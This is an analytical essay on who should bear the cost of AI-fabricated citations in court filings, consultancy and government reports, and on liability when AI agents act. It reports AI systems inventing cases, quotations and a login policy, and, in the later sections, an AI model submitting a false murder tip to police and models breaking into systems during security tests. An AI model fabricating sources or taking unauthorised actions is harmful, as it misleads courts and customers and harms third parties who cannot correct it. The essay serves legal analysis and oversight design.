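This method fails if the opponent has no lawyer. In the D.C. case, a homeowner, Barry Douglas, represented himself against Deutsche Bank, and the judges themselves noticed that they could not find several cases cited in the bank's brief.

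### Judges, clients and ministers

Judges have good databases and the power to demand copies. Miller found the fakes in *Nuvola* only after the hearing, when she looked up the key cases, as she would have done anyway. In *Dec*, the Seventh Circuit described the extra work of tracing false citations and questioning lawyers as "a case within a case". The Utah court in *Garner* warned that judges can't be expected to verify every citation. Requiring them to do so would shift the expense of checking from litigants to the public and delay other people's cases.

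Judges can't leave all the checking to lawyers either, because their orders bind people. The trial judge in the dog dispute became responsible for the fake cases by adopting an order that cited them. On the view that judges can't delegate this duty, they must read the authorities that a ruling depends on, whoever drafted it.

A client is usually worse placed to check than a judge, because it hired the consultancy for expertise it lacks. The Australian employment department checked every reference in Deloitte's report once it had a reason to, but by then it had paid for work that Deloitte should have done. It is easier for a client to demand a copy of each source, or a link to it, before accepting the report. A minister can't reasonably look up 67 references, but can ask which official opened them.

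### Tool makers

Lawyers have tried to shift some of the blame to companies that sell AI. In *Flowz Digital LLC v. Dalal* (2025), Judge Stanley Blumenfeld of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California could not find one of the cases cited in a brief and doubted the relevance of two others. His standing order required lawyers to disclose AI use and certify that they had verified the output, but the plaintiff's lawyer, Omid Khalifeh, had disclosed nothing. Khalifeh pointed to the advertising for Lexis+ AI in his defence but was sanctioned anyway.

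Other courts have treated specialist tools the same way. An Israeli lawyer blamed an AI-enabled legal database, Takdin AI, for at least eight bad citations. The court struck out the class action and imposed payments of 50,000 shekels, mostly on the association that had brought it. A Pennsylvania judge ordered a $4,000 payment over eight fake citations from a legal research tool. *Lawyer Hit With $4,000 Sanction For AI's Fake Cites* (Mealey's, 2026) quotes a description of the tool as one of the "most premier and frequently utilized legal research tools".

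These rulings settle what a lawyer owes the court, but not whether the lawyer, or a client who lost a case, could recover money from the vendor. Calabresi's test gives some support to such a claim. A company with its own case database can look up every citation before showing it to the user, at almost no cost per citation, and one improvement protects all its customers. Lexis already identifies some fakes after they appear in court decisions. According to UNC Law Library, Lexis is adding a notice to decisions containing "unverifiable citations that may be invalid".

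Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* that fabrication is a foreseeable result of how language models are built. Product liability often depends on whether the maker could have foreseen the harm. They cite *Nazario v. ByteDance*, in which a New York trial court allowed claims about an algorithm's design to proceed, and suggest that claims against AI vendors may become viable. For now, they expect the lawyer to bear the consequences.

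Their evidence comes from a very simplified model of attention, the mechanism a language model uses to weigh earlier text. They represent each kind of content as a list of three numbers: (0.8, 0, 0) for correct law and (0.9, 0.5, 0) for a falsehood. At each step, the model scores each kind by multiplying its numbers by the matching numbers in a weighted average of the text so far, then adding the results. The kind with the highest score comes next. In their simulation of the *Mata* brief, six correct passages precede the first fabrication, so a lawyer who checked only the opening paragraphs would miss it.

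The chosen numbers largely guarantee this result. If the earlier text were entirely correct law, a falsehood would beat more correct law by 0.72 (0.9 × 0.8) to 0.64 (0.8 × 0.8). The simulation illustrates how a sudden switch could happen but is weak evidence that real models switch for this reason. A claimant hardly needs the simulation to prove foreseeability, because Kalai and colleagues have proved that pretrained models make errors, and courts have issued more than 2,000 rulings about fabrications.

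The first of vendors' three main replies is that they warn users. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a defamation suit by Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. The court relied partly on OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT can be inaccurate, and the journalist who received the claim had not believed it. A warning is much less persuasive if the vendor's advertising promises accuracy.

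Vendors can also rely on terms of use that limit their liability. These terms may defeat a claim by the lawyer who accepted them, but the lawyer's client and opponent never agreed to them. The client or opponent would still have to show that the vendor owed them a duty, and that the product caused their loss even though the lawyer failed to check its output.

The strongest reply is that the user controls what happens to the output. A vendor can't tell whether a paragraph will end up in a court brief or a short story. Naboulsi also found that the user's instructions affect how often the model fabricates. It can even be hard to establish what the tool did. Law360's *Judge Warns Fake AI Cites May Need 'Eye-Catching Sanction'* reports that a lawyer told a Connecticut judge he had drafted a filing with Descrybe, a legal research site, but that the company disputes that its product can draft documents.

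These replies work better for general chatbots than for legal products, and better for misread cases than for invented ones. A vendor that sells legal research and promises real citations is probably best placed to prevent citations to nonexistent cases. The lawyer is better placed to judge whether a real case supports the argument, because that depends on facts the vendor doesn't know. Broad liability could also lead vendors to protect themselves by making their models refuse more requests, including some they would have answered correctly.

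### The outsiders who found the errors

In court, opponents or judges found nearly all the fakes, and they had to deal with the documents anyway. The fakes in consultants' reports and government papers were found mostly by academics, journalists and organisations that the documents had misdescribed, none of whom was obliged to look.

Some outsiders can check a citation with almost no effort. Lisa Burton Crawford knew without any research that she had not written the two books Deloitte credited to her, and Katherine Keyes knew she had not written the paper the MAHA assessment credited to her. On Calabresi's test, the supposed author is the best person to catch an invented work. But authors seldom see a report before publication and may never learn that it cites them. An issuer could email the authors named in its main citations a week before release, though this would not catch misreadings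 of older works whose authors have died or moved.

Outsiders choose to examine prominent documents. A confidential report to a company may never have an independent reader, and a routine council paper may have none who cares enough to check it. Journalists may also lose interest as fake references become less newsworthy. Refunds and withdrawals would then become rarer even if the number of fabrications stayed the same, because in these settings an outsider usually has to complain first.

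Outsiders who check reports are also unpaid. A contract could promise whoever finds a fabrication a tenth of any refund, which in the Australian case would have been about A$9,760. This would encourage more people to check public reports, though some would report every broken link. Publishing reference lists with working links would cost less and make checking quicker for everyone.

### Evidence that would settle the allocation

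The most useful figure would be the cost of catching one document that contains fabrications:

cost per bad document caught = c / (p × d)

Here c is the cost of checking one document, p is the share of checked documents that contain a fabrication, and d is the share of those that the checker catches.

If a check costs $500 and drafters catch 90% of the AI-drafted briefs that contain a fake, they spend about $2,500 for each one they catch. This assumes that 22% of AI-drafted briefs contain a fake, as the lowest rate in the Princeton tests implies for briefs with 20 citations. Opponents can't tell which briefs AI drafted, so they would have to check them all. If AI drafted only 30% of those briefs and the rest are clean, 6.6% of them contain a fake. An opponent who catches half of the bad briefs spends about $15,000 for each one. If each bad brief wastes $8,000 of work, as in the Oregon case,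 only the drafter's check is worth its cost.

The result depends heavily on how much extra work checking adds for the opponent. If a lawyer would read the main cases anyway and the added cost is only $100, the figure falls to about $3,000 and checking both sides' briefs makes sense. The detailed bills that lawyers submit with fee claims could help researchers estimate the added cost, if they recorded time spent on citations separately.

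Catch rates are harder to measure, because nobody knows how many fabrications went undetected. Researchers could estimate the total by comparing two independent checks of the same briefs. If opponents found 40 fabrications, auditors found 60, and 30 were on both lists, the estimated total would be 40 × 60 / 30 = 80, and the opponents would have caught half. This method tends to underestimate the total, since both groups find the obvious fakes and miss the subtle ones.

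Researchers could use *Noland* to test whether opponents respond to incentives. They could measure the share of fabrications that opponents reported before the judge did, and compare how it changed after September 2025 in California's state courts and in those of similar states. They should also measure how many fakes lawyers file, because drafters may check less if they expect opponents to catch their mistakes. A duty on opponents would then raise the total cost of checking without making briefs more accurate.

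## Does a false source matter if the conclusion stands?

Checking sources is worth paying for only if fabrications do some harm. Lawyers, consultants and governments have argued that their fabrications did little harm because their conclusions were right anyway. The law firm Butler Snow (2025) cited invented cases in two motions, then told an Alabama judge that "the legal propositions stated were not erroneous". Deloitte stood by its findings, and South Africa's Home Affairs department stood by its policy.

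### The defence and its premises

The argument has three premises:

1. Readers use a document for its conclusion, such as a statement of the law, a finding or a policy.
2. The conclusion is correct, or has enough genuine support without the false source.
3. The writer could delete the false source, or replace it with a real one, without changing the conclusion.

If all three are true, the only harm from the fabrication was the time people spent finding and correcting it, and the remedy should roughly match that loss.

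There are good reasons to think a false source matters little if the conclusion stands. A judge who reads the right rule beside a bad citation still applies the right rule. Readers also tolerate many bad references from human writers, such as those Baethge and Jergas counted in medical writing, and journals rarely retract a paper over one. If citing a real study for something it doesn't say is an ordinary error, it is not obvious why citing an invented study for a true statement should be a scandal.

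The second premise is the weakest, because readers use sources to test whether a conclusion is correct. Without real sources, they have only the word of the writer who vouched for the false ones. In *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (Ritchie, 2025), the law centre told the council that it had not refuted the legal points, and suggested that it look for supporting authorities itself. Ritchie found several of the points sensible, but one, that the council had a duty to house Ayinde, was wrong. Each of the claim's four grounds cited at least one fake case, so the citations did not help a reader tell the sensible points from the wrong one.

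An invented source also means the writer didn't reason as stated, since nobody can form a view by reading a case that doesn't exist. The writer may have had other good reasons, such as long experience, but the document misdescribes them. An invented source matters more in law than in most reports because a court's decision is often what makes a rule law. Whether virtual care helps patients, by contrast, doesn't depend on who studied it.

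Finally, when a source is false, readers can't know whether the writer checked the rest of the document. Deloitte said its errors were confined to the references, but five days later a journalist asked about a false quotation. An issuer can answer this objection by having someone independent check everything else.

### A footnote, a quotation and a reference list

Suppose a report says that many older people live alone and cites an invented article for it. Official statistics would support that claim, so the defence that the conclusion stands works well. The issuer should correct the footnote, tell readers about the change and check the other references.

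The same kind of footnote does more damage in expert evidence. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, Minnesota was defending a law against election deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings). Its expert, Stanford communication professor Jeff Hancock, had used GPT-4o to help draft his declaration. The declaration cited two nonexistent articles and gave the wrong authors for a third, but Hancock stood by every point he had made.

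The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiffs’ Motion* excluded the expert's evidence "even if the propositions are substantively accurate". The judge noted that the expert normally ran his academic citations through reference software but had not done so for a declaration signed under penalty of perjury. Judges can't easily check an expert's claims, so they depend on the expert's care, and false footnotes are evidence of carelessness. NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI ‘Hallucinated’ Citations* (2026) reports a similar ruling in Washington state, where the client's lawyer had helped prepare the expert reports.

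The third premise fails for a false quotation from a judgment, like the one in Deloitte's Australian report, because the quotation would still be false even if another ruling supported the same legal point.

The defence that the conclusion still stands looks strongest when the text never cites the reference list, as in South Africa's white paper. Deleting the list changed no sentence of the policy, which the Department of Home Affairs says came from public consultation and work across departments. But anyone who defends the policy this way concedes that the listed research played no part in it.

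The law requires some policies to be based on evidence, and for those it isn't enough to say that the policy is unchanged. In June 2026 the US health department required groups receiving teen pregnancy prevention grants to teach "body literacy", an understanding of how a healthy body works. Congress had reserved three-quarters of the money for programmes already "proven effective through rigorous evaluation".

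The department gave seven citations to support body literacy. According to Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026), a lawyer for the groups that sued found that two of the articles did not exist and three were attributed to the wrong journals. Those three articles did not support the claims either. One, cited for a point about adolescents, was about infection rates among adults with multiple partners.

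In August Judge Christopher Cooper found the new policy likely unlawful. He wrote that the department could choose its own approach to teen pregnancy but could not impose unreasonable or unexplained conditions on grants. The false citations were only part of the problem. The department had conceded a "near absence" of standards for teaching body literacy, so the policy might have failed even with accurate citations.

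### Johnson v. Dunn

Butler Snow's defence failed in *Johnson v. Dunn*. Frankie Johnson, a prisoner in Alabama, was suing Jefferson Dunn, the former head of the state's prisons. In May 2025 Dunn's lawyers at Butler Snow filed two routine motions, one for permission to question Johnson under oath and the other to make him answer written questions and hand over documents.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama's *Sanctions Order* (2025) lists five false citations in the two motions. One was to *Kelley v. City of Birmingham*, supposedly a 2021 federal ruling that refused to delay this kind of questioning. Johnson's lawyers and the judge could find only one case of that name, a 1939 appeal about a traffic offence.

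William Cranford drafted the motions and sent them to his two supervisors. One of them, Matthew Reeves, asked ChatGPT for cases to support two points and added the results without looking them up. Cranford proofread the additions, then signed and filed both motions. He did not usually check citations that a supervisor had added. William Lunsford, the other supervisor and the leader of the practice group, did not review the first motion. He skimmed the facts and headings of the second and approved it about 15 minutes after receiving it.

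Butler Snow had warned its lawyers about AI in June 2023. They needed written permission from the head of their practice group to use it for research, and they had to check the results in full. Reeves admitted he knew of the limits and had ignored them.

Johnson's lawyers pointed out the false citations on 15 May. Judge Anna Manasco searched for the cases herself, and the next day she ordered the opposing lawyers and their firm to explain. Three hours later, Lunsford asked to be excused from the hearing, before he had looked into the problem. Manasco refused. The opposing lawyers admitted the fabrications the following Monday.

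Manasco then had to find a rule that applied. Rule 11 exempts motions about discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, and Alabama's rule on candour covers only false statements that a lawyer knows to be false. She therefore relied on the court's inherent power, finding that all three men had been so indifferent to whether the citations were true that their conduct was equivalent to bad faith.

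She publicly reprimanded them, removed them from the case and referred them to the bar. They also had to send her order to every lawyer in their firm, and to the clients, opposing lawyers and judges in all their pending cases. She released the firm because it had taken reasonable steps to prevent the misconduct.

She did not suspend the three lawyers, largely because of an unusually thorough audit. Butler Snow checked every citation in the team's filings since April 2023 in Alabama's federal courts and the appeals court above them. It then paid another firm, Morgan Lewis, to repeat the work. Twenty-eight Morgan Lewis lawyers checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings and found no other fabrications. Even at $25 a citation, their review would have cost $60,000, and it probably cost much more. The audit is good evidence that the team's other filings in those courts were sound, but few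 issuers could afford one like it.

Real cases supported the same points, but Manasco called this "a stroke of pure luck" and refused to reduce the penalty for it. She also thought a reduction would encourage lawyers who already feel sure of the law to use AI without checking it. Her second reason is more persuasive, because lawyers who feel sure are the least likely to check, and all of them would expect the reduction, including those who turn out to be wrong.

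### Did the penalty exceed the harm?

In *Reasonable or Overreach?* (2025), Artigliere, a retired Florida judge, and Hamilton, a law professor, argue that the court went too far in sanctioning the lawyers. They point out that the motions were routine and stated the law correctly, and that Johnson's side lost only the time it took to expose the errors. The lawyers admitted their fault, and two of the three hadn't known that the third, Reeves, used ChatGPT.

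Other judges had been more lenient. Five days before Manasco's order, an Illinois bankruptcy judge imposed a $5,500 fine because a lawyer had filed invented authorities, and ordered that lawyer and a senior partner to attend training. In *Lacey*, the special master made the firms pay but declined to punish the individual lawyers.

Artigliere and Hamilton want judges to score four factors as low, medium or high: the harm, each lawyer's culpability, the efforts to put things right and the need for deterrence. Mostly low scores would lead to a corrected filing, payment of the opponent's fees or training. High scores would lead to removal from the case, suspension or referral to the bar.

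They are most convincing on culpability. Reeves broke a policy he knew about, while Cranford trusted a senior colleague, yet both received the same penalties. Manasco answered that none of the three had tried to check the citations. That explains why all three were at fault, but it doesn't show that their fault was equal.

They are less convincing on harm. Their own test counts excessive use of court time, and Manasco had to search for the cases, hold a hearing and write a 51-page order. Another judge could reasonably score that as medium or high, so the test might make judges' reasons clearer without making the penalties much more consistent.

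Deterrence is harder to judge. Manasco inferred from the number of earlier cases that fines and embarrassment don't work, but case counts are weak evidence of that. Her argument about this particular client was stronger. The state attorney general's office told her that Lunsford was still its "counsel of choice", and a fine means little to lawyers who keep the work. *When AI Policies Fail* (Artigliere, 2025) reports that the firm had received more than $40 million from the client since 2020. A $5,000 fine would have been about 0.01% of that.

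### Who was harmed and who was repaid

Manasco's sanctions did not compensate anyone. She awarded no fees to Johnson's lawyers, who had exposed the fakes, and the case stayed on hold for another 30 days while Dunn's new lawyers prepared. Butler Snow did promise not to charge Alabama for anything connected with the false filings.

Opponents in some later cases recovered their costs. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* reports awards of more than $47,000 and $55,000 in two Alabama cases in March 2026. In the first, *Rivera v. Triad Properties*, the court also suspended the lawyer for three months and removed the lawyer and the firm from the case.

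An opponent can also gain more than it lost. In *Ayinde*, the council had ignored court orders so thoroughly that Ritchie barred it from defending the claim and ordered it to pay £13,500 of Ayinde's costs. Because of the fake cases, he then cut that sum to £6,500 and made Ayinde's lawyers pay the council £4,000. This left the council £11,000 better off, although it had claimed only £5,147 for its application about the fakes and related work. About £7,000 of that gain came out of the fees and funds of the law centre, a charity that had got a seriously ill homeless man housed.

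Clients can lose far more than their lawyers do. The special master in *Lacey* threw out the client's discovery request even though he acknowledged she was "clearly not at fault". He reasoned that lawyers would stop filing fake law if their clients could lose a motion or a case over it. In *Couvrette*, the clients lost their claims entirely. Clients can sue their lawyers, but they generally have to prove that they would otherwise have won. Rejecting a client's motion or claim is a poor way to punish a lawyer, because the innocent client with the strongest claim loses the most.

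Manasco was fairer to Dunn. She let his side file corrected motions and found that losing his lawyers wouldn't cause him hardship because the attorney general's office had others ready.

People outside the case or contract rarely get any remedy. Deloitte's Australian report assessed a system that can penalise welfare recipients, but only the department received a refund. Nobody has shown that the false sources harmed any recipient. If officials had kept a faulty rule because of the report, the people who lost payments would need their cases reopened, because a share of Deloitte's fee would not help them much.

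Winning in court may not bring money either. K-12 Dive reports that Cooper did not immediately restore the millions of dollars in cancelled teen pregnancy grants, saying the matter might belong in another court. The public also pays for the hours judges spend on fake cases, and fines recover little of that cost.

### Fault, harm or reliance

A remedy could depend on fault (how badly the writer behaved), harm (how much the fabrication harmed other people), or reliance (how far anyone acted on it). The same document can lead to very different remedies depending on which of these is used.

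| | *Johnson v. Dunn* | Deloitte's Australian report | South Africa's white paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | High, because nobody checked despite the firm's policy | High, because staff missed the errors and hid the use of AI from the client | High, if somebody attached sources that the authors never used |
| Harm | Modest: extra work and a delay | Modest for the department, unknown for welfare recipients | Little that anyone has identified |
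| Reliance | None known, because the judge learned of the fakes before ruling on the motions | Possible, if officials acted on the affected passages | Probably slight, because the text never cites the list |

A remedy based on fault treats careless writers alike, whether or not their conclusions were right, but it may leave victims unpaid. A remedy based on harm gets victims their money back, but a careless lawyer pays very little if the opponent catches the false source early. A remedy based on reliance helps people who acted on a false source, but they can be hard to trace, and an issuer whose report nobody used owes nothing.

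It makes sense to base punishment on fault, compensation on harm, and the extent of any correction on reliance. Johnson would then have recovered his lawyers' costs, and his opponents would still have been reprimanded. Lacey's lawyers would have paid without her losing the motion. An issuer could argue that its conclusion still stands to reduce the compensation it owes, or to show that no decision needs reopening, but this would not excuse its failure to check.

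## What carries over when AI systems act

Each false source described so far appeared first in a draft that somebody could have read before it did any harm. An AI agent, meaning a system that sends messages, files forms or makes payments, may write something and send it in a single step, so a fabrication can take effect before anyone has seen it.

### A refund promise, an invented policy and a false tip

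The best-known early case involved a chatbot that could only answer questions. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book flights between Vancouver and Toronto. The airline's chatbot told him that customers who had already travelled could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two tickets for C$1,630.36 and applied for the discount within a week. Air Canada refused to pay because its actual policy excluded claims made after travel.

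In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy, but Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another, although courts expect lawyers to check what a chatbot tells them.

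The ruling is narrow despite its fame. Moffatt won because Air Canada had been negligent, and the airline made that easy to find by not saying what kind of system its chatbot was. A company with good testing records might have defended itself better. The chatbot may not have been a language model, since Moffatt used it 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. An employee could have written the wrong answer in advance.

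The second case certainly involved AI. In April 2025 users of Cursor, a programming tool, found that switching devices logged them out. Customers who asked why got an email from "Sam" saying that this was "expected behavior" under a new login policy. Fortune reports that Sam was an AI bot and the policy did not exist. Some users reportedly cancelled their subscriptions before a cofounder, Michael Truell, acknowledged the mistake. A software bug caused the logouts, according to Particle.news' *Cursor AI's Support Bot Hallucination Leads to User Cancellations*. The company fixed the bug, announced refunds and began labelling AI-written replies.

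The third case involved no customer. On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model made by the AI company Anthropic, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. The model's instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions", as Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*.

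The model wrote the tip as a witness who had seen somebody matching "the description" near the scene. The webpage gave no description of the killer, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The model also asked the police to get in touch but left the contact fields empty. The tip went to the site's spam and never reached an investigator.

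By the department's account, Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The department called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes this and other cases in which the company's models took actions they should not have, some on government websites. The company said the cases had "minimal real-world impact". Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes one case in which a model was supposed to stop before submitting forms to a government site but submitted them.

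### What is different about an action

Someone signs a brief and files it on a particular date, but nobody at Air Canada approved its chatbot's promise to Moffatt, and nobody at Cursor read the emails from its support bot, Sam, before they went out. At both companies, the last human decision was probably to deploy the bot, long before any customer asked it anything.

Some actions are also hard to reverse. A judge who learns of a fake case before ruling can ignore it, as happened in *Johnson v. Dunn*. But a company can't take back a confidential file that its AI agent has emailed to a stranger, and it may never recover a payment to a fraudster. Moffatt could not return the flights and would not have booked them at full price.

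The number of actions to check can also be very large. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which the company's models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did, but missed a set that contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those.

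A person who spent one minute on each of the 9.2 million items would need about 77 working years, so Anthropic had to use the same kind of system it was checking to do the review. That review covered only actions already taken. It found no other break-ins as serious as the first four. Anthropic discovered the false tip 19 days after publishing those results, though a search for break-ins would not necessarily flag a polite message on a public form.

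### Who is bound by what an agent does

Contract law dealt with part of this problem before language models existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every US state except New York has adopted, lets two computer programs form a binding contract even if no person reviewed the terms. A company whose agent orders 500 chairs can't refuse to pay just because nobody read the order. A consumer who makes a mistake while ordering from a company's program can sometimes cancel if the program offers no chance to correct it, but the company has no matching right when its own program makes the mistake.

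A party may still rely on the ordinary law of mistake, but the Singapore Court of Appeal's decision in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020) shows how little that can help. After a fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange, automated programs traded at about 250 times the market price. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. The court held that Quoine had no right to cancel them, because a contract is void for this kind of mistake only if the other side knew about the mistake. Since programs cannot know anything, the majority asked what the programmer of B2C2's software had known, and found that the programmer had not known of any mistake.

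That reasoning depended on the programs being deterministic, meaning that the same input always gave the same output. A programmer can foresee what such a program will do. But the person who sets up a language-model agent may have had no belief about the deal it later makes, so a court would need another way to decide whether one side had taken unfair advantage.

When harm occurs outside a contract, a defendant may try to blame the AI system. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The statute would have ruled out the argument that Rivers rejected in *Moffatt*. The person suing must still prove negligence or some other legal wrong, and the defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was partly to blame.

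The EU's revised Product Liability Directive goes further for the harms it covers. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. If the technology is too complex for the person to prove the defect and the causal link without excessive difficulty, a court can presume them.

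The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data, but not purely financial loss. A developer could be liable if its agent wiped somebody's family photographs, but not if its chatbot promised a false discount. A European in Moffatt's position would therefore need to rely on contract or consumer law. The directive also would not have helped the Philadelphia police, because only individuals can claim under it.

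Singapore has concentrated on what organisations should do beforehand. In January 2026 its Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, published a voluntary framework for agentic AI. It advises organisations to limit the tools and data an agent can reach, to require human approval before important steps, such as irreversible actions, and to make particular people responsible for each part of the system. It also warns of automation bias, the habit of trusting a system because it has usually been right. Organisations face no penalty for ignoring the framework, though a judge elsewhere might use it as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

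### Personal sanctions

A lawyer's responsibility for court papers carries over fairly easily when an AI system files them. In US federal courts, a filing made through a lawyer's electronic account counts as signed by the lawyer if the lawyer authorised it and their name is in the signature block. An AI agent with access to the account could therefore file a paper with the lawyer's valid signature.

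Deciding what the lawyer authorised is difficult. Suppose a lawyer tells an agent in March to handle routine filings, and in May it files a motion citing a fake case. Most judges would probably hold the lawyer responsible, even though the lawyer never saw the motion. The attorneys in *LNU* could not excuse themselves by blaming the law graduates who wrote their brief, and an agent is a weaker excuse because it has no duties of its own.

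Bad faith would be harder to prove when an AI agent files for a lawyer. In *Mata*, Schwartz had reason to doubt one of the cases he cited, but a lawyer who never opens the agent's filings doesn't suspect any particular citation. In a court that punishes only bad faith, lawyers could therefore reduce their risk of punishment by reading less. An objective standard avoids this because the judge can ask whether it was reasonable to let an agent file without review.

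Outside the professions, there may be no signature to rely on or licence to revoke. The most obvious human error behind the Philadelphia tip was that the agent's instructions did not rule out submitting forms. Such an omission is harder to punish than a lawyer's failure to read a cited case, because a lawyer can read every case in a brief but nobody can list everything an agent should not do. Still, this was a fairly large omission for an agent working on live websites. A regulator could reasonably expect a developer to give such an agent a short list of permitted actions instead of a list of forbidden ones.

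### Refunds and compensation

Compensation carries over better than punishment when AI systems act, because it doesn't require working out who should have read what. Moffatt did not need to identify the employee responsible for the chatbot. The airline had to pay because it had put the chatbot on its website and gained from using it.

When an AI agent causes harm, a payment based on the losses, as in *Moffatt*, is usually a better remedy than a refund of the fee, like Deloitte's. A company might pay $20 a month for an agent that sends $50,000 to the wrong account. Refunding the $20 would leave nearly all of the loss uncovered, and the agent's vendor may have limited its liability to roughly the fee. The people harmed are also often not parties to the contract, so a refund would not go to them.

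Its weakness is that many of the losses will be too small to pursue. Moffatt waited 15 months for C$812.02. If a chatbot gave the same false promise to 1,000 customers, each of whom lost C$650, and 2% of them claimed, the company would pay C$13,000 for C$650,000 of harm. A company that keeps a record of its bot's conversations could find the other 980 customers and pay them without waiting for claims, and a regulator could require it to do so.

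Some of the people harmed have no loss that a court can easily price. The Philadelphia police spent time tracing the tip, but if an investigator had followed it up, the victim's family might have suffered most.

### Withdrawal

South Africa withdrew its AI policy with a single notice, but an organisation whose agent has sent 5,000 letters must find out which were wrong and contact those recipients. It can do this only if it kept a full record. By then, some recipients will already have paid bills they did not owe.

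Speed therefore matters more when an AI system acts than when it writes a report. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the false tip and another nine to tell the police. An agent taking 1,000 actions a day would have taken 72,000 before anyone noticed a problem. Because detection accounted for most of the 81-day delay that the police complained about, a rule requiring companies to report incidents within three days of discovering them would have saved less than a week.

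The closest equivalent to withdrawing a document is removing the agent's ability to act. Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also moved some public tests offline. Like the South African Home Affairs department's review of its older documents, this addressed errors nobody had found yet as well as known ones. But Anthropic decides for itself when the monitoring is good enough. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, which studies AI oversight, welcomed the disclosure and said it showed the need for independent verification.

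The police had a fair complaint, but they learned of the tip only because Anthropic told them. Courts usually treat lawyers who admit their errors more leniently than those who don't, and the argument for leniency is stronger when an AI agent made the error, because outsiders are less likely to find it. An opponent can check a fake case in a public filing, but a false tip in a spam folder looks like thousands of other messages. A company that expected a heavy penalty for reporting the tip might say nothing.

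### Checks before the act

Certificates carry over poorly to AI systems that act. Under Florida's rule, a signer vouches for the legal authorities cited in one filing, but nobody can honestly vouch for thousands of messages they have not read. A person could instead certify facts about the system, such as which actions it can take, how the company tested it and who can stop it. An auditor could check such a certificate, but it would not show that any particular message was true.

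Automated lookups carry over well to AI agents when the agent cites something software can find. A law firm could block an agent from filing a brief until every case in it has a match in a legal database. The same method could stop a support bot from describing a policy that is not on the company's list. A lookup would not have worked for the false murder tip in Philadelphia, because no database records what passers-by remember. A technical block on submitting forms would have stopped the tip, even if nobody had foreseen it.

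Anthropic says its new tools blocked every case in its report in its own tests. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the tools will block future cases, because their builders already knew what the reported cases looked like.

Disclosure is more useful for agents than for briefs. A judge can look up a citation whether or not the lawyer used AI, but Cursor's customers had no way to look up the login policy that its support bot, Sam, had invented. A label on Sam's emails would have given them a reason to ask a person. A police officer would have treated a tip differently if it had been labeled as written by software. The label has to be added automatically, since a model that invents a witness can't be relied on to add it.

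### One reviewer and 1,000 notices

An example shows what human review can achieve. Suppose a city's water department uses an agent to send 1,000 notices a day. Of these, 950 are payment reminders, which the department can correct with a second letter if they are wrong. The other 50 order a contractor to cut off a household's water the same day, and the department can't undo the hours without water.

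The agent gets 1% of each kind of notice wrong, or 10 errors a day, including one wrongful disconnection every two days. A reviewer needs four minutes to compare a notice with the customer's file and catches 90% of errors at that pace. The reviewer can check 90 notices in six hours of concentrated work. A wrong reminder causes $20 of harm, a wrongful disconnection causes $2,000, and a reviewer costs $300 a day. All these figures are illustrative.

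| Arrangement | Reviewers | Errors sent per day | Wrongful disconnections per day | Harm per day | Harm plus reviewers' pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 10 | 0.5 | $1,190 | $1,190 |
| Every notice, four minutes each | 12 | 1 | 0.05 | $119 | $3,719 |
| Every notice, one reviewer | 1 | 8 | 0.4 | $952 | $1,252 |
| A random sample of 90 | 1 | 9.2 | 0.46 | $1,094 | $1,394 |
| All 50 disconnections and 40 reminders | 1 | 9.2 | 0.05 | $283 | $583 |

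Proper review of every notice prevents the most harm, but it takes 12 people, which would probably cancel out the savings from using an agent. The department may be tempted to give all the reviewing to one person, who would have about 22 seconds per notice. It could then claim that a human reviews everything, though four out of five errors would still go out under the table's assumptions.

In the last two rows, the same reviewer works the same number of hours and the same number of errors get through. Approving the disconnections first cuts the harm by about three-quarters because the reviewer's time goes to the notices that can do the most damage. Hiring 11 more reviewers to cover everything else would pay for itself only if a wrong reminder cost more than about $400.

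Random sampling is useful for catching sudden faults, although the table shows that on a normal day it costs more than it saves. If a change to the billing database raised the error rate from 1% to 10%, the reviewer would expect to find about eight errors in the sample of 90 on the first day and could stop the agent. Without a sample, the department would have to wait for complaints. That is why it is worth spending the reviewer's spare time on 40 reminders, even though few of them are wrong.

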